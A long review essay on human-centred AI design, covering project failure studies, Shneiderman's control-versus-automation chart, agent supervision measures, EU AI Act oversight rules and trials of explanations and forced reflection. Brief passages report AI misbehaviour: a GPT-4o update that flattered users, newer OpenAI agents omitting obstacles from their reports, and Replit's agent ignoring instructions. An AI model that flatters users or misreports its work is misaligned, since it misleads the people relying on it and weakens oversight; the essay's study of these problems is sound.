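Studies of product teams examine decisions about what to build closer to when they are made. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a study in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Karunakaran thinks problems start in the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. The researchers were there while the projects were under way, so they did not have to rely on what people remembered after a failure. However, they studied only one company, and most of the four years came before generative AI was common in offices.

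Nur Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 designers and product managers for a 2023 study of how practitioners use Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of design advice. People used it for design problems, but also to teach themselves about AI, to communicate with colleagues in other roles and to write guidance for their own companies. They wanted more help with the earlier step of finding a problem worth giving to AI. This fits RAND's interviews well, even though designers and engineers might be expected to blame different things. Advice about how to present a model's output comes too late if the team has chosen the wrong problem. The study looked at how people use one set of guidelines, so it can't show how many teams ignore them.

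### Slow organisations

In a rival explanation, design matters much less. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. On this view, a well-designed tool may still go unused for years while a company sorts out its budgets, rules and responsibilities.

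Some of the survey evidence supports this. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. These workers evidently didn't need a better interface to start using AI. A procurement executive reported being unable to justify to the chief executive a tool that made the team faster but didn't directly change revenue or costs. Of the IT leaders in Gartner's survey who had succeeded with AI, 26% reported full executive support.

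Other evidence from the same interviews suggests that the product itself matters. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because the purchased tool gave her rigid summaries that she could hardly customise. One lawyer is weak evidence, but this is the right sort of comparison because her employer and her work were the same with both tools. The vendor said that the underlying technology was the same too. If so, the difference lay in how the vendor had built the product around the model.

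Early in their report, Challapally and colleagues call learning the core barrier, meaning that the tools don't retain feedback or adapt. Later, however, they call organisational design the dominant barrier.

An advocate of human-centred design could reply, on a fair reading of the ISO standard, that budgets, rules and responsibilities are part of the context of use, so a proper study of that context would have revealed them. But calling every organisational obstacle a design failure is circular, just as it is to call every pilot's error a design failure. A design team can discover that a clinic won't get paid for using a tool, but it can't change the payment rules. It therefore seems better to reserve the design explanation for obstacles that a design team could have removed, such as having to retype a result.

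### Why 38% of answers is not 38% of failures

Among Gartner's IT leaders who had suffered setbacks, 38% said that poor or limited data had directly caused a project to fail, and 38% said that skills gaps were holding AI back. A project can fail for several reasons at once, as flight 610 did, so these percentages are not shares of a total, and the first does not mean that data caused 38% of failures. The percentages also do not measure how often successful projects had the same problem. If 38% of successful projects had poor data too, poor data would not help to explain why the others failed.

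Dataconomy made the same error with RAND's interviews when it wrote that 84% of AI implementation failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". RAND interviewed people rather than following a sample of projects to see how they ended, so the 84% can be at most the share of interviewees who blamed leaders, not a share of failures.

Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because different groups of respondents can share a blind spot. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, reports that three studies, including RAND's, all traced failed analytics projects to causes such as unclear goals, unrealistic expectations and poor data, and not to the sophistication of the algorithm. Gartner likewise says that the sophistication of the model does not drive returns. Yet its respondents saw failures most often in ambitious uses, such as systems that repair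 themselves and agents that manage workflows, where they had expected more than AI could reliably do. This seems to be a limit of the models, so some of these failures may disappear as models improve, even if nobody redesigns the systems around them.

Self-report is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. An engineer who blames the boss, or a vendor who finds that companies need what it sells, could have said the same thing whatever caused the failure. Many of the IT leaders Gartner surveyed said their projects had failed because they had expected too much, too fast, and they had little to gain by admitting it.

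## What designers and regulators propose for trustworthy AI

Designers, employers and lawmakers have to decide what a trustworthy AI system would look like. In an influential 2020 design framework, Shneiderman argues that a machine can do more without leaving its user with less control. Other researchers have proposed specific controls and working arrangements. The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty, but the duty does not apply yet.

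### Control and automation as separate scales

Shneiderman replaces Sheridan and Verplank's single scale with a chart that has two axes, human control and computer automation. He uses pain relief in hospital to show what a designer might build in each quadrant:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a safe dose from sensors and the patient's condition. Staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre. |
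| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | A machine chooses the doses, using sensors, the time of day and the patient's activity. |

A machine that chooses painkiller doses alone has no sensor that can measure how much pain the patient feels. Patients know how much pain they feel, so giving them a trigger adds information as well as control.

Shneiderman usually aims for high human control and high automation, but not always. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so it needs high automation and low human control. Since nobody can step in, its makers have to test it extremely carefully and keep monitoring it in use. Playing the piano calls for high human control and low automation, because people want to do it themselves. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

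His best example of a product that is high in both automation and user control is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person's face on the screen to correct it. Among writing tools, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) rates a program that writes everything by itself as high in automation and low in control, and an assistant that keeps interrupting as low in both.

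Too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. Shneiderman's examples of excessive automation include Tesla's Autopilot and MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Human control is excessive when people can make deadly mistakes that the machine could easily have blocked. Aircraft therefore prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

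His account of MCAS is doubtful, however. He writes that its designers believed it could not fail, but Boeing had considered unwanted activations and relied on pilots to correct them. The 737 MAX's design therefore included human control, but Boeing had not checked whether ordinary crews could exercise it in a real failure.

### Whether the two scales are independent

The best pain pump scores high on both human control and automation partly because the patient and the software control different things. The patient decides when to have a dose, and the software decides how large it is. The patient doesn't choose the dose size, so for that decision more automation still means less human control.

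The camera avoids the trade-off in a different way. It sets the focus, but the user can check the setting and change it before taking the picture. This works because a photographer usually has a few seconds to spare and can recognise a blurred face.

Human control is harder to maintain when an agent acts quickly. If an agent takes *m* actions a minute, each with immediate effect, and its user can properly judge *r* actions a minute, the user can check at most *r*/*m* of the actions. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and the user can judge 4, at least 80% go unchecked. If the agent becomes twice as fast, at least 90% do. More automation then means less control, unless the designer makes the agent wait, lets the user undo its actions, or has it ask only about the few that matter. Shneiderman's interface principles include reversible actions, a continuous display of what the system is working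 on, and a report when it finishes. Automation and human control are therefore independent only when a designer makes them so. This may be enough for Shneiderman's argument, because he claims only that good design can achieve high levels of both.

What the scales measure also matters. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis "AI autonomy" and calls autonomy excessive when it is high and human control is low. By that definition an airbag is excessively autonomous, although Shneiderman thinks high automation and low human control are right for an airbag. And if autonomy means acting without human control, a system can hardly be high on both scales.

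Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still needed to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review of educational software, shows why this is difficult. One system can have several features with different levels of control and automation, so the whole product may not have a single place on the chart. The review also ties human control closely to people's sense of agency, and people can feel in control when they aren't. A better measure might count how many of a machine's decisions a user could have changed in time, and how many of its mistakes they corrected. Without such a measure, the chart is a useful prompt for designers, but nobody can use it to test whether systems high on both scales are safer.

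### Three supports outside the interface

Shneiderman thinks AI systems need more than a good interface. He wants engineers to make them reliable by keeping detailed logs, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, running benchmark tests, and continually checking data for poor quality and bias. Managers should make them safe by committing to safety, inviting staff to report problems, having internal boards review failures and near misses, and publishing reports of failures. Independent oversight from regulators, professional bodies, certifiers, auditors or insurers should make them trustworthy.

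Several of the faults behind the Lion Air crash fit this list, such as the airline's delay in processing a report about the previous flight. But the 737 MAX also shows the limits of the third support, independent oversight. Shneiderman gives the FAA as an example of an independent overseer, and its supervision of Boeing was too loose. An overseer needs the staff and information to find a fault, and enough independence to refuse approval.

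Oversight also doesn't seem to make a system trustworthy, if "trustworthy" means deserving trust. Inspecting a lift can give people a reason to believe it is safe and can push its manufacturer to take more care, but a certificate doesn't make a badly built lift any safer.

### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman's concern for human control also explains why he objects to calling AI a teammate. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes his argument that the word encourages designers "to emulate human abilities" when they should be using what computers do differently, such as advanced sensors and information-dense displays. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for the result. The review notes that most researchers do not share his view, and that some criticise the examples its supporters use. Cameras, thermostats and lifts do seem like easy cases, because their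 users can say exactly what they want by pressing a button, whereas someone who asks an agent to "sort out" a travel booking has not said exactly what they want.

*Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) replies that teammates don't have to be equals. It says that members of human teams differ in ability, responsibility and authority, and that an AI teammate should never take control away from a person. It adds that designers can learn from more than thirty years of research on teamwork. Some opponents say that AI understands too little about the world and itself to be a teammate. The usual answer, given in *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, a discussion on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website, is that search and rescue teams pair people with dogs.

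Both sides keep a human in charge, so part of this dispute is about terminology. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* suggests "sidekick" instead, for something that does some of the work and helps a person do the rest. The two sides also disagree about how much initiative AI should take. A designer who thinks of AI as a teammate will probably make it alert the user when it detects a problem, while one who thinks of it as a tool may put the same information on a display and leave the user to act. An agent that asks about an ambiguous instruction can prevent a mistake its user would have missed, but constant questions wear people out. Researchers could compare the two designs without agreeing on what to call them. They may need to, since the term "teammate" has spread faster than the evidence about it, according to *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how such labels affect people's acceptance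 of AI.

### Guidelines for designers

Frameworks like these leave a designer with a lot to work out. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published 18 more specific guidelines for interaction between people and AI. They cover first use, normal use, problems, and changes over time. Applied to tools like those in hospitals, a few of them might look like this:

- Make clear how well the system can do its job. An AI stethoscope could tell the doctor that only about one in three people it flags for heart failure has it.
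- Choose the right time to act. Software could hold back a low-priority warning until a nurse next opens the patient's record.
- Make it easy to dismiss or correct the system, and make clear why it did what it did.
- Do less when in doubt, for example by asking a question or offering several possibilities.
- Learn from users' behaviour, but update the system cautiously and tell users what has changed.

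Following a guideline does not guarantee a good result. The Thai eye-screening system followed the guideline to do less when the result is uncertain, since it rejected poor images, but someone still had to study the clinics to find out what should happen after a rejection.

### Pausing a machine without switching it off

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervenability" to mean that people can temporarily change what an automated process does without shutting it down or permanently reprogramming it. One example is automatic brakes in lorries, which sometimes react when a car joins the motorway too close in front. Some drivers switch the brake assistant off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and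 signals that it has done so.

Herrmann describes six levels of intervention, in order of the mental effort they take. Most of his examples for decisions about individual cases involve an AI system that orders and delivers goods for a warehouse:

1. Pause it. A manager delays an order until a storm has passed.
2. Change one decision. The manager enters the special requirements of an emergency.
3. Change a rule for the present case. Certain goods temporarily lose their priority.
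4. Experiment. A route planner avoids one road to see whether deliveries get faster at rush hour.
5. Change what happens in future cases. Certain orders wait until a supplier has updated its warranties.
6. Intervene where several processes depend on each other. The manager holds one order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries need the decision.

He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them, so their order is a hypothesis. His advice about repeated interventions is more immediately useful. If drivers press the button at every slip road, somebody should change the brake assistant, and the software needs to record interventions to make such patterns obvious.

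Herrmann expects people to have many automated processes running at once, as in a smart home, and no time to control each one closely. He therefore wants intervention to be an exception. This is realistic, but it depends on someone noticing when to intervene, which is easy in his examples, such as when a driver sees a group of children approaching a car that is parking itself. It is harder to notice that an agent has left a paragraph out of a report.

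Automatic resumption also relies on the automation usually being right. On flight 610, the captain's trim switch worked rather like one of Herrmann's temporary interventions, because it stopped MCAS for only a few seconds. A clear signal that MCAS was about to resume would have helped, but the crew needed to turn it off for good. Users of a system that can fail dangerously need to be able to stop it as well as pause it, and they have to know which to do.

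### Measures for supervising agents

Mitchell and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the person supervising an agent may be tired, distracted or out of practice. They propose six groups of measures, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents:

| Group | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's | Accepting the agent's answer without thinking |
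| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only outside agreed limits, and presents related changes together | Too many requests |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Supervision that has stopped working unnoticed |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Deskilling |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Fatigue |
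| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Reasons to approve everything |

Some of these measures conflict. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software could ask "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. The question might make someone think before deleting a database, but a person who sees it many times a day will soon type anything to dismiss it. Developers therefore have to reserve such interruptions for a few actions, presumably irreversible ones. Firm limits on what an agent may do avoid this problem because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

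Planting errors is probably the most informative proposal, because it would let an organisation estimate what share of errors its own reviewers correct, which largely determines whether the review is worth doing. The estimate would be rough. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that 60% catch rate would be about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss.

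Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures, so a reviewer whose manager looks at review times can leave a document open without reading it.

Separating the roles of user and reviewer is also hard, because the person using an agent is often the one supervising it and wants the task finished. Someone booking a holiday at home cannot appoint a second reviewer as a company can.

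One objection is that people will learn to judge agents as they learned to judge search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as part of a longer plan. Another objection is that better training will make agents so reliable that they won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on people's approval is a poor remedy if those people approve things carelessly. Their reply is reasonable for now, but if serious errors become very rare, organisations will find it harder to justify paying for breaks, rotations and second reviewers.

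### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

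- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A false match can do a great deal of harm in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but this rule does not apply in those fields if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

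The AI Act's duty on automation bias requires only that people can remain aware of the problem. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training people about the bias only partly corrected it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can warn hospitals about over-reliance but does not decide how many cases an hour their staff are expected to review.

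Enforcement will be difficult too. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button, but will find it much harder to determine whether a tired reviewer would press it.

None of this applies yet. The original start date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already regulates.

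The amendment left the core obligations unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but it softened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to support the development of that knowledge.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that companies following the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

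### When oversight rules protect a bad system

Some critics think rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. The sample is not representative of policy, because Green deliberately sought out controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, which account for ten of the 14 documents on discretion. Without those ten, discretion would be the main principle in only 4 of 31 documents.

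Green argues that all three kinds of rule rest on the false assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is also easy to evade, because an agency can have someone approve each decision without looking at it. Worse, he thinks, the rules make bad algorithms acceptable, since officials can point to the human reviewer whenever anyone questions the algorithm.

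Green's best example is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never changes any is pointless.

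He also describes how blame moves down to the person nearest the decision. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked further, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving the detective such a system.

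Green gives good evidence of how officials use human oversight to defend these tools, but does not show what they would have done without that defence. Some might have given up the algorithm, but others might have used it with no human check. He also overstates how poor human supervision is. He cites the study in which child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but treats it as an exception. In most studies people catch some errors, which can be valuable as long as nobody uses it to excuse a system that should not be in use.

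Green would keep human review but require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. This is more demanding than Shneiderman's independent oversight. Good evidence about how people perform with a particular tool is scarce, so strict rules would delay useful systems along with bad ones.

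### Objections to putting users first

Giving users what they like can harm them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that one new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

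The problem extended beyond one company. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' behaviour more often than other people did, and users still preferred and trusted those models. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which people favourably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

A defender of human-centred design can reply that counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a poor way to study users. ISO's definition of usability includes whether people reach their goals as well as whether they are satisfied, and a team that followed users for a month might have seen the harm. This reply is convincing when the goal can be checked, such as getting a program to run. It is less convincing when someone asks whether to leave their husband, because it is hard to say what an effective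 answer would be. A designer who overrides the user's preference in such a case is deciding what is good for them.

In his 2005 essay *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful*, Don Norman, who had done much to popularise user-centred design, argued that designing for particular users may make a product worse for everyone else, and that adding whatever users ask for makes it complicated and incoherent. He noted that people had learned to play violins and drive cars, which were developed without formal user studies. Norman wanted designers to study the activity more than the individual, and thought that someone with a clear vision should sometimes ignore what users say.

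The example of the flattering chatbot partly supports Norman, because a designer who had thought about the activity of seeking advice would have asked what good advice is. But violins and cars are successes that survived, and many designers with a clear vision have made things that nobody could use. The ISO process also starts with people's tasks, so Norman's criticism applies better to teams that collect opinions than to teams that watch people work.

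A different objection is that users are not the only people affected. Facial recognition software could suit the detective who uses it and still lead to the arrest of an innocent man. Advocates can fairly say that "human-centred", in ISO's sense, already covers such people. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, goes further and proposes that people indirectly affected by an AI system should be able to influence its results or even veto them.

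A designer who considers everyone's interests still has to choose between them when they conflict. A recruiter with 500 applications wants to get through them quickly, while each applicant wants careful consideration. Giving every rejected applicant a veto would make the tool useless. A right to ask for human review afterwards is more practical, but Green points out that it puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, and many of them will not know about the right or have the means to use it. A conflict like this needs a law, or a decision by someone the public can hold to account, because a design team cannot settle it by doing more research.

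Consultation can also be just for show. A hospital could sign a contract for an AI tool, then interview some nurses about the colour of the alerts and announce that nurses had helped to design it. The usual reply is that people should be involved earlier and have some real power, as Green proposes. Two useful questions are whether the participants could have stopped the project and what changed because of them. In Detroit, police leaders introduced facial recognition even though many people opposed it.

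Giving the public real power also creates problems. The people who come to a public meeting may not resemble those the algorithm will be used to assess, and a majority can approve a tool that mostly harms a minority. Even a well-run consultation can't replace testing, because nurses, for example, can say whether they would welcome an alert but can't know in advance how often they will follow a wrong one.

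## Tests of whether the proposed design measures work

A fair test of a design keeps the AI model the same, changes the design around it, and randomly assigns users to the two versions. If one group does better, the model can't be the reason. Such tests are rare outside short online or laboratory tasks. Most trials compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't, which measures the combined effect of the model and its design.

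### The same model in two designs

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), run by Google, is probably the strongest test of this kind. The researchers offered US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. All versions of the chatbot used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same screen. They differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and the user doesn't see.

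The control version had few instructions beyond answering health questions, avoiding medical advice and keeping a running summary for the visit. The redesigned version led people through a sequence, asking about the visit and their symptoms, telling them what was likely to happen, answering their questions and suggesting topics to raise with the doctor.

Afterwards, 73.8% of people with the redesigned version said they felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published numbers, is roughly 5 to 29 points. Three clinicians who knew nothing about the study design rated 272 of the completed conversations. They judged every part of the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the redesigned version and 50.6% of the others, and found no significant difference in safety.

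A few paragraphs of instructions made a clear difference, which is good evidence that design matters but much weaker evidence that the redesign improved anyone's care. Only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a doctor by then, and 13 of those were from the control group. About 70% in each group had raised the topics they prepared.

The clinicians' ratings also showed no significant correlation with users' own ratings of the same conversations, so feeling prepared seems to be different from being well prepared. Users of the redesigned version were more confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%), but the clinicians rated the two versions' lists of topics as almost equally comprehensive. They did think the redesigned version's lists suited the patient better.

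Google's app assigned 5,960 people to a version, but only 802 reached the analysis. Most never started, and the researchers dropped conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or begun in the wrong part of the app. After these and a few other exclusions, 46% of conversations with the redesigned version remained, compared with 37% of those with the control version. Because the exclusions came after people had encountered their chatbot, the two groups may no longer have been comparable, and it is unclear which version this favoured.

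The trial compared one design with a very bare one. It did not test whether studying users leads to better designs. A designer could have found much of the sequence in a library without studying users, because it resembles the printed lists of questions that some clinics give patients.

OpenAI has reported a similar comparison for an AI agent. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it said that in two tests its new models failed more often than the previous model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This was also a test of design, because the model stayed the same.

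Making an agent report obstacles follows Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. But OpenAI measured only what the agent reported, not what users did with the report. The agent also has to detect an obstacle before it can report it, and it may fail to follow its instructions, as Replit's agent did.

### Explanations

Many designers have hoped that explanations from an AI will help people notice when its reasoning is bad. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how these clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' respiratory failure with help from a model that rated how likely each of three causes was. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations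 and 231 to see the ratings alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not correct this, even when the maps highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs.

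The study varied the design by showing heat maps to only some of the clinicians. A likely reason the heat maps failed is that they show which areas the model relied on but leave the clinician to work out why relying on those areas is a bad sign.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies of AI explanations, about one in six, at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

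These were mostly visual explanations of images. Language models can give explanations in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups received GPT-4's advice in different formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Radiologists followed a wrong first answer |
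|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any reasoning. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The advantage of the radiologists who saw the reasoning may have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers, or from getting slightly better answers to begin with.

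The step-by-step format was still ahead after the researchers adjusted statistically for the quality of the AI's answers. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which the AI's answers were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. This comparison excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most. With only 20 cases, the difference between 75% and 80% is a single case, so a larger set might settle the question.

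More worryingly, showing five possible diagnoses seems to have made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong first suggestion. Offering several possibilities when the system is unsure is standard advice to designers, and doctors learn to consider alternatives for the same reason. The formats failed on different cases, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but designers shouldn't assume that a list of alternatives will make people weigh them.

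### Forced reflection and displayed uncertainty

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar that had less. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two randomly assigned designs.

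Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others made people wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

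Forced reflection undid a little under half of the harm that wrong advice had caused. People followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time instead of 64%. But overall accuracy did not change, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's right answers. A rough calculation from these averages puts accuracy on the questions the AI got right at 72% with immediate explanations and 67% with forced reflection. Whether forced reflection is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

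Users' opinions were a poor guide to which designs reduced over-reliance. Users found the forced-reflection designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that asked users which version they preferred could easily choose the one that led to more over-reliance.

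Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11% of the time with forced reflection and 2% without it. Other people did so 6% of the time with it and 3% without it. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient alone, so the apparent inequality depends on the measure.

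In one of the immediate-explanation designs, the AI stated how confident it was whenever it was unsure. People did no better with this than with the explanation alone. Only around 45 people saw each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

A later experiment with language-model answers was more encouraging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI began an answer with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. Designers can easily add such wording, but it helps only if the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong. The overconfident models that Margondai and colleagues describe don't do this.

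All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none shows how people respond to enforced pauses after encountering a hundred of them. The Mechanical Turk workers who swapped ingredients also had little reason to care how well they did, although Buçinca and colleagues offered the best performers a small bonus.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. After three years of training and a one-year internship, they see patients on their own. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check clinical officers' work, and published an unusually detailed account of redesigning it.

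*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version, from 2024, in which the clinician pressed a button and chose one of several kinds of feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up requires them to read a warning before continuing.

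NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool suggested checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect.

Testing with clinicians exposed problems that accuracy scores would not have shown. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. After the launch, staff who watched consultations found that responses had slowed badly as more people used the tool at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

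Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the new version for 11 weeks. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Penda was still adjusting the software during the first month. After that, Penda began coaching clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved compared with their peers.

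| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction, following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The larger reductions cannot be attributed to better design alone, even though the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout. Penda improved the software, coached its staff and gave them time to get used to the tool, and no group received only one of these. The trial randomised access to the tool but did not compare different designs of it. The improvement between periods is also uncertain. The p-value for the change, calculated from the published confidence intervals, is about .07 for treatment errors and .18 for diagnostic errors.

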